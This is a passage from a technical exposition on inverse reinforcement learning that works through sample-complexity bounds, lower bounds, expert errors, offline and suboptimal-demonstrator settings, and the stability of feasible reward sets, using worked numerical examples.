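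At t = 0.01 the expected share is 34.3%. With N = 1,000, the observer expects 687 arrivals in state 3 out of 2,000 trials and needs at least 667. The standard deviation is 21, so the count falls below 667 in about 17% of datasets. With N = 10,000, the observer expects 6,867 arrivals and needs at least 6,667. The standard deviation is 67, so the threshold is three standard deviations below the expected number, and the count falls below it in about 0.1% of datasets.

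The existence of a solution is not enough, because the returned reward also has to lie in the true wedge. That wedge allows R2/R1 to range from 0.97 to 1.031. The returned reward balances the two estimated inequalities, which puts it inside the wedge if t₁ and t₂ differ by less than about 0.02. A normal approximation then gives these probabilities:

| Samples of a2 in each state (t = 0.01) | No solution | Solution, but not compatible | Compatible reward |
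|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |

At 1,000 samples a wrong reward is more likely than no reward, and the observer has no direct sign that it is wrong.

About 5,000 samples in each state, or 15,000 in all, are enough for 95% confidence. With n = d = 3, k = 2, α = 1/3, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the logarithm in the theorem is log 480 ≈ 6.17, and 64/(αβ²) is 1.92 million. At γ = 0.1 the bracket is 1.2/0.81 ≈ 1.48, and the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁷ samples. At γ = 0.9 the bracket is 2.8/0.01 = 280, and the bound is about 9 × 10¹¹ samples.

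The comparison is slightly unfair, since the theorem also covers an observer who has to estimate a1. If the observer also estimates a1 from N samples per state, the chance of finding no solution rises to about 25% at N = 1,000 and 1.7% at N = 10,000. About 10,000 samples of each action in each state then give 95% confidence at either discount factor. With α = 1/3, the theorem's bound corresponds to 8.7 million samples per state at γ = 0.1, which is too high by a factor of almost a thousand, and 310 billion at γ = 0.9, which is too high by a factor of tens of millions.

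Much of the excess at γ = 0.9 comes from the second step of the proof, which allows errors in P_a1 to compound over the discounted future. They hardly compound in the example, because a1 sends the agent to a random state from anywhere, which erases the effect of the previous move. If the expert's action kept it near the same place for a long time, an error would persist through many moves, so part of the dependence on γ is real in some environments.

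The discount factor γ does not affect whether the estimated problem has a strict solution. Each reward corresponds to one value function V, and in terms of V the inequalities are (P̂_a1(i) − P̂_a(i)) V > 0, which do not contain γ. Discounting affects only which reward the method selects and how estimation errors distort it.

The bound is loose for a second reason, which remains even if a1 is known. The error in F̂ is then the error in the frequencies, and Komanduru and Honorio's inequality for an observer who can start in any state gives about 383,000 samples per state, still 75 times more than necessary. The inequality guards against an error of β/2 in every transition probability, but the only combinations of errors that matter in the example are the sum of t₁ and t₂, which determines whether a solution exists, and their difference.

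The bound has the right dependence on the margin β. In the example, the number of samples needed per state is close to 0.5/β², while the theorem's bound at γ = 0.1 is 867/β².

### Experiments

Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on random Markov decision processes with 5 states and 5 actions and with 7 states and 7 actions. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. For each size they generated 30 processes and checked that all were strictly separable. They then estimated the transition probabilities from different numbers of samples, computed a reward, and counted a success if the reward satisfied the true inequalities.

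In the main experiments, each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability. Komanduru and Honorio collected the transition samples by starting in random states and choosing actions uniformly at random, not by observing the expert.

Komanduru and Honorio compared the support vector method with Ng and Russell's linear program on both sizes of process. On the 7-state processes they also compared it with Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Laplacian prior, and a method based on Gaussian processes. The support vector method reached 100% success with slightly more samples than they regard as sufficient, and the other methods did much worse. A further test with 10 states, 10 actions and 20 repetitions used the same margin.

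Ng and Russell's program maximises the sum over states of the smallest gap in each state, so it can leave a gap of zero in one state in return for a large gap in another. Even a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can then make the zero gap negative. The support vector method instead maximises the smallest gap over all states.

The comparison with the other three is less informative. Success meant that the expert's policy was exactly optimal under the true transition probabilities, which is the property Komanduru and Honorio's method was designed to achieve. Apprenticeship methods aim for behaviour about as valuable as the expert's, which this criterion does not measure. Komanduru and Honorio defend the criterion for cases where the goal is to reproduce the expert's policy rather than to achieve a similar value.

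Komanduru and Honorio give the sufficient number of samples as order n² log(nk)/β², without constants. For 7 states and 7 actions, that expression is about 1.9 × 10⁷. With the constants included, and with δ = 0.05 and α = 1/7, the theorem gives about 1.4 × 10⁹, 75 times as many. The experiments also use a discount factor of 0.1, which is an easy case for the theorem. At γ = 0.9, its bound for the same processes would be about 105,000 times higher.

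Dexter and colleagues varied the margin in their continuous-state version by generating problems with a range of values of 1/β. They ran 160 trials at each number of samples. The margin had a large effect on how many samples the method needed, as the theory predicts.

### Lower bounds

The theorem gives a number of samples that is always enough for one method. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) later studied how many samples every method needs, using a family of n problems with two actions. In each problem, the expert's action leads to a uniformly random state, and the other action's transition probabilities differ only slightly from uniform. Each problem has its own reward, which explains the expert in that problem and in no other problem in the family. A method that reliably finds a compatible reward would therefore also identify which of the n problems produced the data.

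Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how well anyone can do that. If the data contain little information about which problem is the true one, any guess is often wrong. Since the transition probabilities in the family are so similar, each observed transition adds only a little information. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that every method fails at least half the time on average over the family if

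m ≤ [(½ log n − log 2) / (2n(n − 2)β²)] × (1 − n√(n − 2) β) + 1.

This is of order log n/(n²β²). It seems to imply that problems with more states are easier, but the margin cannot stay fixed as n grows. The construction works only if β is at most 1/√(2n(n − 1)(n − 2)), which shrinks roughly like n^(−1.5). At that largest permitted margin, the bound becomes

m ≤ (n − 1)(½ log n − log 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1,

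which is of order n log n.

Both formulas are stated for large n. The factor ½ log n − log 2 is zero for n = 4 states and negative for fewer, so the bounds are trivial for the three-state example. For 7 states and β = 0.0032, the first formula gives about 370 samples, while the upper bound is 1.4 × 10⁹.

This gap comes partly from the constants and partly from the dependence on the number of states. When d = n, the upper bound is of order n² log(nk)/β², so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about n⁴. They agree on β, which matters more for well-posedness. Because the lower bound applies to every method and includes the factor 1/β², no algorithm can solve problems close to Regime 2 with a fixed amount of data.

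The 2021 paper also reports simulations of the same five methods on 7 states with β ≈ 0.0032, and of two of the methods with β ≈ 0.0056. All of them succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was below or near the lower bound, and improved only well above it. Komanduru and Honorio take this as support for the bound, but the support is weak, because a method that needs a million samples will also fail with 370. The results would look the same if the true requirement were far higher than the bound.

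### Actions with the same effect

Komanduru and Honorio exclude zero constraint vectors, arguing that F(a, i) = 0 would mean there is no distinction between the policy of always playing a and the expert's policy. But the vector concerns only state i, and the two policies may differ in all the others.

A duplicate action in even one state makes β zero. On the 16-by-16 grid, an expert who stays in a corner has two duplicate actions, since both moves into the walls have the same effect as staying. If moves never fail, the estimates are exact after the observer has tried each action once, and the program then contains the constraint 0 ≥ 1, which no reward satisfies.

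If the effects are random, chance differences between the estimates add a spurious constraint instead. Suppose the three-state example at t = 0.01 has a third action a3, which has the same effect as a1 in state 1 and as a2 in states 2 and 3. With a1 known, the true vector F(a3, 1) is zero, and its estimate is a short vector in a random direction. The estimate gets shorter as N grows, but its direction stays random, and only the direction determines which rewards have a nonnegative gap.

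The spurious constraint therefore rules out a random half of all reward directions. The true wedge is so narrow that it almost always falls entirely inside or outside that half. In about 49% of datasets the constraint excludes every truly compatible reward, and this percentage does not fall with more data. With 10,000 samples per state, a3 raises the chance of finding no solution from 0.1% to about half.

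The after-the-fact check detects the problem. The estimated margin is never larger than the largest coordinate of any single estimated vector. Where the true vector is zero, the estimate is all error, so its coordinates are at most ε whenever the error bound holds. The norm of R̂ is then at least 1/ε, and the reward fails the check. This happens at every sample size, so the observer never gets a reward that passes.

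The observer can avoid this by merging actions whose estimated effects in a state differ by no more than the possible error. Merging loses nothing if the actions are identical, but it discards a real constraint if they differ slightly. How much this matters depends on the purpose.

Suppose that a3 in state 1 is a near-duplicate of a1, with a true constraint vector of (0.0005, 0.0005, −0.001). The reward (0, 0, −1) satisfies this constraint, which conflicts with no other constraint, yet adding it lowers β from 0.01 to 0.001 and raises the number of samples the theorem requires about a hundredfold. An observer who gets the constraint wrong will predict a3 where the expert plays a1, which counts as a complete failure under Komanduru and Honorio's criterion. Each time the agent makes this mistake, it reduces its reward by a thousandth of the penalty for one visit to state 3.

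Rescaling the constraint vectors does not help when the transition probabilities are estimated. Multiplying a constraint vector by a positive number does not change which rewards are compatible, and Peña and colleagues show that scaling all vectors to equal length gives the best value of one version of Renegar's condition number. With exact data, this would remove the effect of the near-duplicate, but with estimated probabilities it also multiplies the vector's error by the same factor.

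Another remedy is to tolerate some violated inequalities. Shalev-Shwartz and Singer point out that strict separability is fragile in classification too, where a single example that appears twice with opposite labels makes it impossible. They replace the smallest gap with the average of the k smallest gaps, where the analyst now chooses k. If this average is a positive number ρ for some reward, fewer than k inequalities have gaps below ρ under that reward. In the example with one spurious constraint, if k = 2, the reward (0, 0, −1) typically has a positive average at 10,000 samples, because its other gaps outweigh the small negative one.

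However, the relaxed method also returns rewards for some problems that are truly in Regime 1. An observer who uses it can no longer treat the absence of a solution as evidence that the expert does not maximise a state-only reward, and has to decide in advance how many contradictions to attribute to noise.

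## Errors and gaps in the observed behaviour

The calculations so far took the expert's policy as known, but an observer has to estimate it too. With state-only rewards, a small error in a transition probability is harmful only near Regime 2. An error in the policy can be harmful however small it is, because the feasible reward set of an exactly optimal expert depends only on the policy's support, the set of actions it plays with positive probability in each state. The feasible set therefore jumps when an action's probability changes from zero to any positive number.

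In their 2023 paper on tasks of fixed length, Metelli and colleagues show how far the feasible reward set can jump when the expert's policy changes slightly. They consider rewards between −1 and 1 and measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference in any entry. They compare feasible sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. In a state where all actions lead to the same next state, only the immediate reward matters. If the expert always plays a1 there, the reward could be 1 for a1 and −1 for a2. If the expert also plays a2, even once in a million visits, the two actions must have equal rewards, and the nearest such reward is 0 for both. The two feasible sets are therefore at least 1 apart, which is half the largest possible distance.

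### One wrong action

People sometimes make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or missing a turning. Research on records that contain such mistakes goes back at least to *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations* (Melo, Lopes and Ferreira, 2010). If the observer assumes exact optimality, a single mistake turns an inequality into an equality, because the wrong action must then be exactly as good as the right one.

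In the three-state example at t = 0.01, the expert always plays a1, and the compatible rewards with R3 = 0 form a wedge in which R2/R1 lies between 0.97 and 1.031. If the expert plays a2 once in state 1 by mistake, the condition R2 ≥ 0.97 R1 becomes R2 = 0.97 R1. The other two conditions then require R1 to be nonnegative, so the only direction left is (1, 0.97, 0). This seems to identify the reward up to scale and a constant, but the slip contains no information about the reward. The observer would infer the same direction from an expert with the reward (1, 1, 0) who made the same slip.

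A slip in state 3 has a worse effect than one in state 1. It turns the condition R1 + R2 ≥ 0 into R1 + R2 = 0, which conflicts with the other two conditions unless both rewards are zero, so only constant rewards remain. It is also the more obvious mistake. Under the reward (1, 1, 0), a2 is worth 1/6 less than a1 in state 3 but only 1/100 less in state 1.

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. Suppose the expert plays a2 by mistake in one visit out of a thousand in every state, and the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. The observer's conclusion then depends on which slips the record happens to contain:

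| Visits to each state | No slip, correct wedge | One false direction | Only constant rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The policy estimate improves from row to row. But the assumption that the expert never errs is wrong, and a longer record is more likely to contain evidence against it.

At t = 0.01 the wedge is so narrow that the false direction is close to the true one, but in wider wedges it can be far off. At t = 1/3, any reward with nonnegative R1 and R2 is compatible, so the expert's reward may be (0.2, 1, 0), which is five times as high in state 2 as in state 1. After one slip in state 1, the observer infers (1, 0, 0), which gives states 2 and 3 the same reward. In general, the observer infers a reward on the edge of the wedge where the wrong action is as good as the right one, wherever in the wedge the true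 reward lies.

With state-action rewards, each mistake the expert makes for the first time sets one more of the penalties A(i, a) to zero. Suppose an expert on the 16-by-16 grid plays the right action 99% of the time and each of the four others 0.25% of the time. After about 4,000 visits to each cell, there is a 95% probability that the record contains all 1,280 state-action pairs, which leaves only degenerate rewards. A model in which the expert errs according to a known rule avoids this problem, but it replaces the assumption that the expert is optimal with an assumption about how the expert errs.

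### Missed actions

The opposite error occurs when the expert plays an action that is missing from the record. If the expert plays the action with probability p, the probability that it is still missing after N visits to the state is (1 − p)^N. For p = 5%, this is 36% after 20 visits and first falls below 5% after 59.

A missed action enlarges the feasible reward set because the observer uses an inequality where an equality holds. The set still contains the true reward, but it also contains rewards incompatible with the expert's full behaviour. Suppose the expert in the three-state example has the reward (1, 0.97, 0) and, being indifferent in state 1, plays a2 there in 5% of visits. An observer who sees a2 in state 1 correctly infers the single direction (1, 0.97, 0), but one who misses it can infer only that the reward lies somewhere in the wedge.

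A single appearance of a2 in state 1 may thus be a slip, which the observer should ignore, or a sign of indifference, in which case a2 should count as optimal. How often an action appears can help to distinguish the two. Suppose the expert makes each possible slip in 1% of visits and plays each tied action in at least 10%. An observer who makes 200 visits to a state and ignores actions that appear fewer than ten times has at most a 0.4% chance of overlooking a given tied action, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of mistaking a given slip for a tie. But optimality puts no lower limit on how often an expert plays a tied action. For example, someone who is indifferent between two routes may take the same one for years out of habit.

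Metelli and colleagues assume such a limit. In their analysis of experts who randomise, the observer knows a number π_min such that the expert plays each action either never or with a probability of at least π_min. They prove that every reliable method then needs at least

S log(1/δ) / (4 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

samples, where S is the number of states and δ the permitted probability of failure. (This version is for policies that do not change over time.) For 256 states, π_min = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 19,000 samples. If the observer knows that the expert is deterministic, 256 are enough, one for each state.

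For small π_min the bound is roughly proportional to 1/π_min, so it grows to infinity as π_min approaches zero, and the problem is not learnable without a positive lower limit on π_min. Metelli and colleagues give a method that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the accuracy the observer wants, because an estimated support is either right or wrong. Estimating transition probabilities, by contrast, takes fewer samples as the tolerance grows.

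The assumption protects only against missed actions. The method of Metelli and colleagues treats every recorded action as optimal, so even a rare mistake by the expert removes the true reward from the set of feasible rewards.

### States the expert never visits

Some gaps remain however long the observer watches, because the expert may never visit some states. A commuter who drives to work every day provides no evidence about what they would do in another city. The usual definition of a compatible reward requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, so the observer would have to know what the expert does in all of them.

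*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies an observer who has only a fixed set of records. It replaces the usual definition of a compatible reward with a weaker one, which requires only that no other policy collects more of that reward from the expert's starting states. What the expert would do in states it never reaches then doesn't matter, because those actions add nothing to its total reward. The new feasible set contains the old one and equals it if the expert reaches every state.

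Under the weaker definition, the observer still needs to know where the other actions lead, so Lazzati and colleagues also give the observer a second set of records, from an agent who may explore more than the expert does. They prove that, even under this definition, if the agent's policy never reaches some state-action pair, the observer cannot learn the full feasible set, however many records it has.

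Lazzati and colleagues bound the feasible set between an inner set and an outer set. They consider every environment that agrees with the true one wherever the records provide evidence. The inner set contains the rewards that are compatible with the observed behaviour in all of these environments, and the outer set contains those that are compatible in at least one. They prove that no larger inner set and no smaller outer set can be learned from the same records. If the records cover every state-action pair, all three sets coincide.

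The inner and outer sets can differ widely, as in the two-room example. Suppose the observer has seen only an agent that always goes right and doesn't know where "go left" leads. If "go left" also leads to the right room, the agent's choices make no difference and every state-only reward is compatible, so the outer set contains them all. If it leads to the left room, R(right) must be at least R(left). Rewards that satisfy this inequality are compatible wherever "go left" leads, so they form the inner set. In this example the inner set happens to be the true set of compatible rewards, but the observer cannot know this.

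With state-action rewards, the inner set is much more restrictive. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the data come only from the expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might have the same transition probabilities as the expert's, in which case the two can differ only in immediate reward.

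This excludes every expert who accepts a lower reward now for a higher one later. Suppose that going right from the left room gives a reward of −1, going left and staying there gives 0, and each step in the right room gives 1. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and is optimal. But if going left also led to the right room, it would be worth 9, so the reward is not in the inner set. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning from the expert's records alone comes close to plain imitation and has the same limits. If the observer also knows the consequences of another action in a state, and they differ from those of the expert's action, the inner set contains reward functions that give the other action a higher immediate reward.

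The amount of expert data needed depends on the rarest state the expert visits. If the expert visits a state in one trajectory out of a thousand, the observer needs about 3,000 trajectories to see it with 95% probability. As with missed actions, the amount needed does not depend on the desired accuracy, because the expert in this work is deterministic and one visit reveals its action.

With finite records, the estimated brackets may be wrong. Lazzati and colleagues therefore widen the gap between them by also admitting every environment whose transition probabilities are close enough to the estimates. Checking exactly whether a reward belongs to these wider brackets is a hard optimisation problem, so they let the two sides of each inequality use different environments. This makes the inner set even smaller and the outer set even larger, but a computer can then check a reward quickly. With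 high probability, every reward in the inner set is compatible and every reward outside the outer set is not. The records are not enough to classify the rewards in between. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the brackets to test rewards that other algorithms propose, and they tried this on records of highway driving.

### Experts who are only nearly optimal

A mistake by the expert can rule out the true reward when the observer requires exactly optimal behaviour. An observer who tolerates a small loss can keep the true reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures how compatible a reward is with the expert's behaviour, instead of classifying it as compatible or not. The less the expert loses under a reward relative to the best possible policy, the more compatible that reward is.

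Suppose the expert in the three-state example slips in state 3 once in a thousand visits, with t = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and a starting state chosen at random. Under the reward (1, 1, 0) the expert loses about 0.0005 out of a possible total of 6.67. Under the opposite reward (0, 0, 1) it loses about 0.65. Exact optimality rules out both rewards, but their degrees of compatibility differ greatly. The degree of compatibility changes continuously with the policy, and an expert who slips half as often loses about half as much.

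However, a constant reward does better than either, because every policy has zero loss under it. The 2025 paper also defines a feasible set for an expert whose loss is known to lie between L and U. If L is zero, this set contains every reward under which the expert is exactly optimal, including the constant ones. If L is positive, the set excludes all of these rewards, but it is generally no longer convex, which makes it harder to search.

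The effect of the tolerance also depends on the unit of the reward, because dividing a reward by a thousand divides the expert's loss by a thousand. With a tolerance of 0.001, the opposite reward (0, 0, 1) fails the test but (0, 0, 0.001) passes it, although both rank all policies the same way.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an observer who watches one optimal expert and several weaker ones. Its example is a racing team that has data from professionals, test drivers and beginners. For each weaker expert, the observer knows a bound ξ on how much less reward that expert collects than the optimal one from any starting state.

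In the explicit formula for the feasible reward set, A(i, a) is the loss from playing a once in state i and then continuing optimally. A weaker expert's total loss is the sum of these losses over all its wrong actions, so the bound becomes

Σ (discounted visits to i) × (probability of a in i) × A(i, a) ≤ ξ,

where the sum runs over all states and actions, and the inequality holds for every starting state. Without weaker experts, the penalties A(i, a) only have to be nonnegative. Now they also have upper limits, for every action that a weaker expert plays and the optimal expert does not.

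In the two rooms, suppose the optimal agent always goes right, while a hesitant agent tosses a coin in the left room to decide whether to go. Starting in the left room, the hesitant agent makes 1.82 expected discounted visits to it and stays put on half of them. If the observer knows that this agent's expected discounted return is at most 1 below the optimal agent's, the penalty for each unnecessary stay is at most 1/0.91 ≈ 1.1. The true penalty is 0.9. Observing another agent that behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information. A bound of 1/(1 − γ) or more on an agent's loss also adds none, since no policy can lose more than that when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

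Poiani and colleagues conclude that weaker experts can shrink the feasible set considerably. They are right about its size, but weaker experts do not rule out any ranking of the policies that the optimal expert allows. Any reward compatible with the optimal expert satisfies every positive bound after division by a large enough number, and it stays between 0 and 1. The bounds therefore limit only how strong the expert's preferences can be. They are informative if the observer knows the reward's unit, for example because part of the reward is a known sum of money.

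Weaker experts also increase the amount of data needed. For an optimal expert only the support matters, but the inequality above contains the weaker expert's action probabilities. If a weaker expert rarely plays an action, the limit on that action's penalty is ξ divided by a small probability, so a small error in estimating the probability changes the limit a great deal. Poiani and colleagues prove that for small enough ξ the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the inverse of the smallest such probability.

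### Several imperfect demonstrators

Often no optimal expert is available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) uses several demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound ε on its loss. Rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and losses are discounted averages per step. The paper keeps a reward if no demonstrator's loss under it exceeds that demonstrator's bound.

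A new demonstrator can only remove rewards, and it removes at least one exactly when it would lose more than its bound under some surviving reward. Consider the reward that gives the same value to every state-action pair in the existing records and zero to the rest. This is a copying reward for the whole group, since every earlier demonstrator is optimal under it. If the records contain Z pairs and a new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on other pairs, it loses α/Z under this reward. A bound below α/Z is therefore sufficient to eliminate the copying reward. With 256 recorded pairs and α = 1/2, the bound has to be below about 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, since the average reward on a grid with 1,280 pairs is only 0.0008.

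The surviving set approaches the optimal expert's feasible set under either of two conditions. In both cases, the declared bounds must be high enough to include the rewards the observer is looking for.

One condition is that some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies is close to the optimal occupancy and the same weighted average of their bounds is small. The optimal expert's loss under any surviving reward is then at most the distance between the averaged and optimal occupancies plus the averaged bound. No single demonstrator's occupancy has to be close to the optimal one.

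The other condition does not require closeness. A reward is wrong if the optimal expert would lose more than δ under it, and each wrong reward has to be excluded by some demonstrator's bound. A demonstrator's bound excludes a wrong reward if the demonstrator loses its full declared amount, to within δ, under some reference reward compatible with the optimal expert, and moving from that reward to the wrong one raises the optimal expert's return relative to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound. Finitely many demonstrators are enough to exclude all the wrong rewards in this way, but their bounds have to be nearly exact. A generous bound never excludes the true reward, but it may not exclude many others either.

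Even the best bounds leave some wrong rewards in the set. Any reward, even one that ranks all policies in the reverse of the right order, can be averaged with a constant reward that has 99.99% of the weight. The mixture ranks the policies in the same order as the original reward, but no policy loses more than 0.0001 under it, so it stays in the set for any bound of at least that size. The set can therefore lie entirely within the optimal expert's feasible set only if some bound is zero, which means that one of the demonstrators is optimal. With positive bounds, the two conditions guarantee only that each remaining reward is numerically close to some compatible one.

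Bounds that are too low do not produce a contradiction either, because a constant reward satisfies all of them. The set of compatible rewards is therefore never empty, and an observer who overrates the demonstrators gets no warning. If the bounds are unknown, the paper recommends starting with generous ones and lowering them gradually while checking how well the recovered reward performs.

An experiment tested the approach on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. The demonstrators differed in which portals they knew. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories per demonstrator and measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. When each demonstrator knew exactly one portal, so that none was close to optimal, the loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. The loss for a maximum-entropy method, which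 fits a single model of noisy choice to all the trajectories, barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the tested approach and from 0.594 to 0.330 for the maximum-entropy method.

All demonstrators had the same declared bound of 0.1, even the one who knew all 20 portals and was optimal. The bounds alone cannot explain such low losses, because many wrong rewards satisfy a bound of 0.1 when they are diluted until nearly constant. Among the rewards that satisfied the bounds, the method also chose the one under which the demonstrators outperformed a deliberately poor policy by the largest margin, and a nearly constant reward gives only a small margin.

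## Reporting every compatible reward, or choosing one

An observer often has one expert, one environment and no prospect of more data. The observer can still give the inverse problem a unique answer by reporting the whole feasible reward set, which is itself unique, or by adopting a rule that picks a single reward from it.

### The whole set as the answer

If the answer is the set of all compatible rewards, it always exists and is unique, so well-posedness depends only on its stability. Metelli and colleagues (2023) measure stability by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one.

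This distance is only useful for bounded rewards. Multiplying a compatible reward by a positive constant keeps it compatible and multiplies its distance to the nearest reward in the other set by the same constant. Without a bound, any two different sets would therefore be infinitely far apart.

The central step of their proof turns a reward compatible with the true environment into a nearby one compatible with the estimated environment. By the explicit formula, the original reward is V(i) − γP_a(i)V − A(i, a) for some V and A. We keep both functions and replace the true transition probabilities by the estimates:

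r̃(i, a) = V(i) − γ P̂_a(i) V − A(i, a).

This reward has the required form for the estimated environment, so the expert's policy is optimal there. It differs from the original by γ(P_a(i) − P̂_a(i))V, which is small if the estimates are good and V is not too large. If ε is the largest of these differences, r̃ may fall outside the allowed range of −1 to 1 by up to ε. Metelli and colleagues therefore divide it by 1 + ε, which brings it back into range without changing which policies are optimal. The rescaled reward is within 2ε/(1 + ε) of the original. The same step works from the estimated environment to the true one, so it bounds the distance between the two sets.

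The tasks have a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, so no value exceeds H. As a result, ε is at most H times the largest total error in any row of transition probabilities. With 20 steps and a total error of 0.001 per row, the two sets are at most 0.04 apart. This assumes the observer knows the support of the expert's policy.

In the three-state example, when t falls from 0.01 to −0.01, the problem moves from Regime 3 to Regime 1, and every non-constant state-only reward becomes incompatible. If the observer instead admits state-action rewards and starts from the reward (1, 1, 0) with γ = 0.9, the step above only lowers the reward for a2 in states 1 and 2 from 1 to 0.982. This gives the expert's action a small bonus over a2, which is enough to offset the error.

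The stability thus depends on allowing rewards that explain behaviour partly by a preference for the action itself, as the copying reward does entirely. Metelli and colleagues show that it disappears under three common restrictions. For rewards that depend only on the state, they give an example in which the expert's action leads to one of two states with probability 1/2 + ε/4, and the alternative leads there with probability 1/2. An observer who estimates the first probability as 1/2 − ε/4 reverses the inequality between the two states' rewards, and the true and estimated reward sets are at least 1 apart however small ε is. If the reward may depend on the action but not on the time step, the sets can stay at least 1/4 apart. If it must also leave a gap of a given size between the expert's action and the others, the estimated set can be empty.

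In the published version, Metelli and colleagues conclude that estimating the transition probabilities is not an efficient way to recover a set restricted in this way. They add that this does not make state-only rewards unlearnable in general. In Regime 3 the state-only set moves continuously, but the margin determines how small the errors have to be. For state-action rewards, one bound covers all environments with the same number of steps.

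### The number of samples

Metelli and colleagues also determine how many transitions an observer needs to estimate the set to within ε with probability 1 − δ. The observer may try any action in any state at any step. For n states and k actions, the answer is of the order of

(H³nk/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + n),

up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

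The lower bound combines two kinds of hard problem. In the first, one unknown action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, and the samples needed to find it with high confidence give the log(1/δ) term. In the second, each action slightly raises or lowers the probabilities of many next states. The observer has to learn the whole pattern, because every part of it matters for some compatible reward, and the samples needed for this give the n term.

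A simple method achieves the same order. It samples every action in every state at every step equally often, and stops when the possible error falls below ε. But the constants differ greatly. For a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 5 million samples and the upper bound is more than a trillion. Zhao and colleagues (2024) worked with a fixed batch of demonstrations, without further exploration. Lazzati and colleagues count Zhao's method among the efficient ones for small state spaces.

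An accurate estimate of the set also limits the loss from acting on a reward in it. If the estimated and true sets are within ε of each other, then for every reward r in the true set, the estimated set contains a reward r′ whose optimal policies lose at most 2Hε under r. With H = 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 4, where total reward can range from −20 to 20.

But the guarantee does not identify which reward in the estimated set is the good one. More data do not help, since even the exact set contains the constant rewards, the copying reward and the expert's own reward without distinguishing between them. Metelli and colleagues leave open how the accuracy of the set relates to the accuracy of a single reward that a particular rule selects from it.

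### A score in place of a set

Lazzati and colleagues also object that the feasible set is impractical to estimate in large environments. The usual way to handle a large state space is to describe states and actions by a few numerical features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on them. This makes ordinary reinforcement learning tractable, but they prove that it does not make the feasible set tractable to estimate.

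The proof works like this example. A customer visits a thousand cafés and orders tea or coffee in each. Coffee is worth 0, and tea is worth the same unknown number θ everywhere, with θ between −1 and 1. If the customer orders tea in every café, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the customer orders coffee in one café and tea in the rest, exact optimality requires θ = 0. An observer who has seen tea ordered in all but one café cannot tell which case holds. In general, the observer needs to see the expert act at least once in every state, however few features there are.

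The 2025 reply is to grade rewards by how much the expert loses under them. In the café example, a customer who orders coffee once loses 0.001 per café on average if θ = 1, so a skipped café hardly affects the score. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The feasible set excludes a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and it also excludes a reward of 0, 1 and 0. The expert loses 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

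To compute the score, the observer estimates the expert's expected total reward by averaging over recorded demonstrations, and estimates the highest expected total anyone could collect by exploring the environment. For one candidate reward between 0 and 1 and a task of 20 steps, about 3,500 demonstrations give the expert's expected total to within 0.5 with 97.5% probability, whatever the number of states. The amount of exploration needed for the second estimate depends on the number of features if the environment has the linear structure, and otherwise on the number of states. An observer who accepts rewards with a score below some threshold can then misjudge only those with scores close to the threshold.

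The score resolves the objection about large environments but not the one about ambiguity, since a constant reward still has a perfect score. The score also does not depend on how a reward ranks the actions that the expert did not choose. Swapping the values of cake and soup in the first reward leaves the score at 0.01, although the original and swapped rewards give opposite predictions for a day without muffins. Lazzati and colleagues defend this by arguing that the demonstrations contain no information about cake or soup. Their algorithm accordingly accepts or rejects a reward that somebody else has to propose.

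### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell chose one reward by solving

maximise Σ_i min_a F(a, i) R − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F(a, i) R ≥ 0 and |R(i)| ≤ R_max,

where a runs over all actions other than a1. For each state, the minimum is the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one. The program makes the sum of these gaps as large as possible, subject to a penalty λ on the size of the reward. Without the limit R_max, doubling a reward would double its gaps and the program might have no best solution.

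Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compare this rule with the economic idea of opportunity cost, since the rule makes the expert's choice as valuable as possible relative to the best alternative. The rule excludes constant rewards wherever a better reward exists. But experts often face close decisions, and their behaviour doesn't imply that the alternatives were much worse.

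The program is also unstable. Suppose again that there are three states and that a1, which the expert always plays, leads to a uniformly random state. This time a2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with these probabilities:

- from state 1: 0, 0.5 and 0.5
- from state 2: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6
- from state 3: 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6

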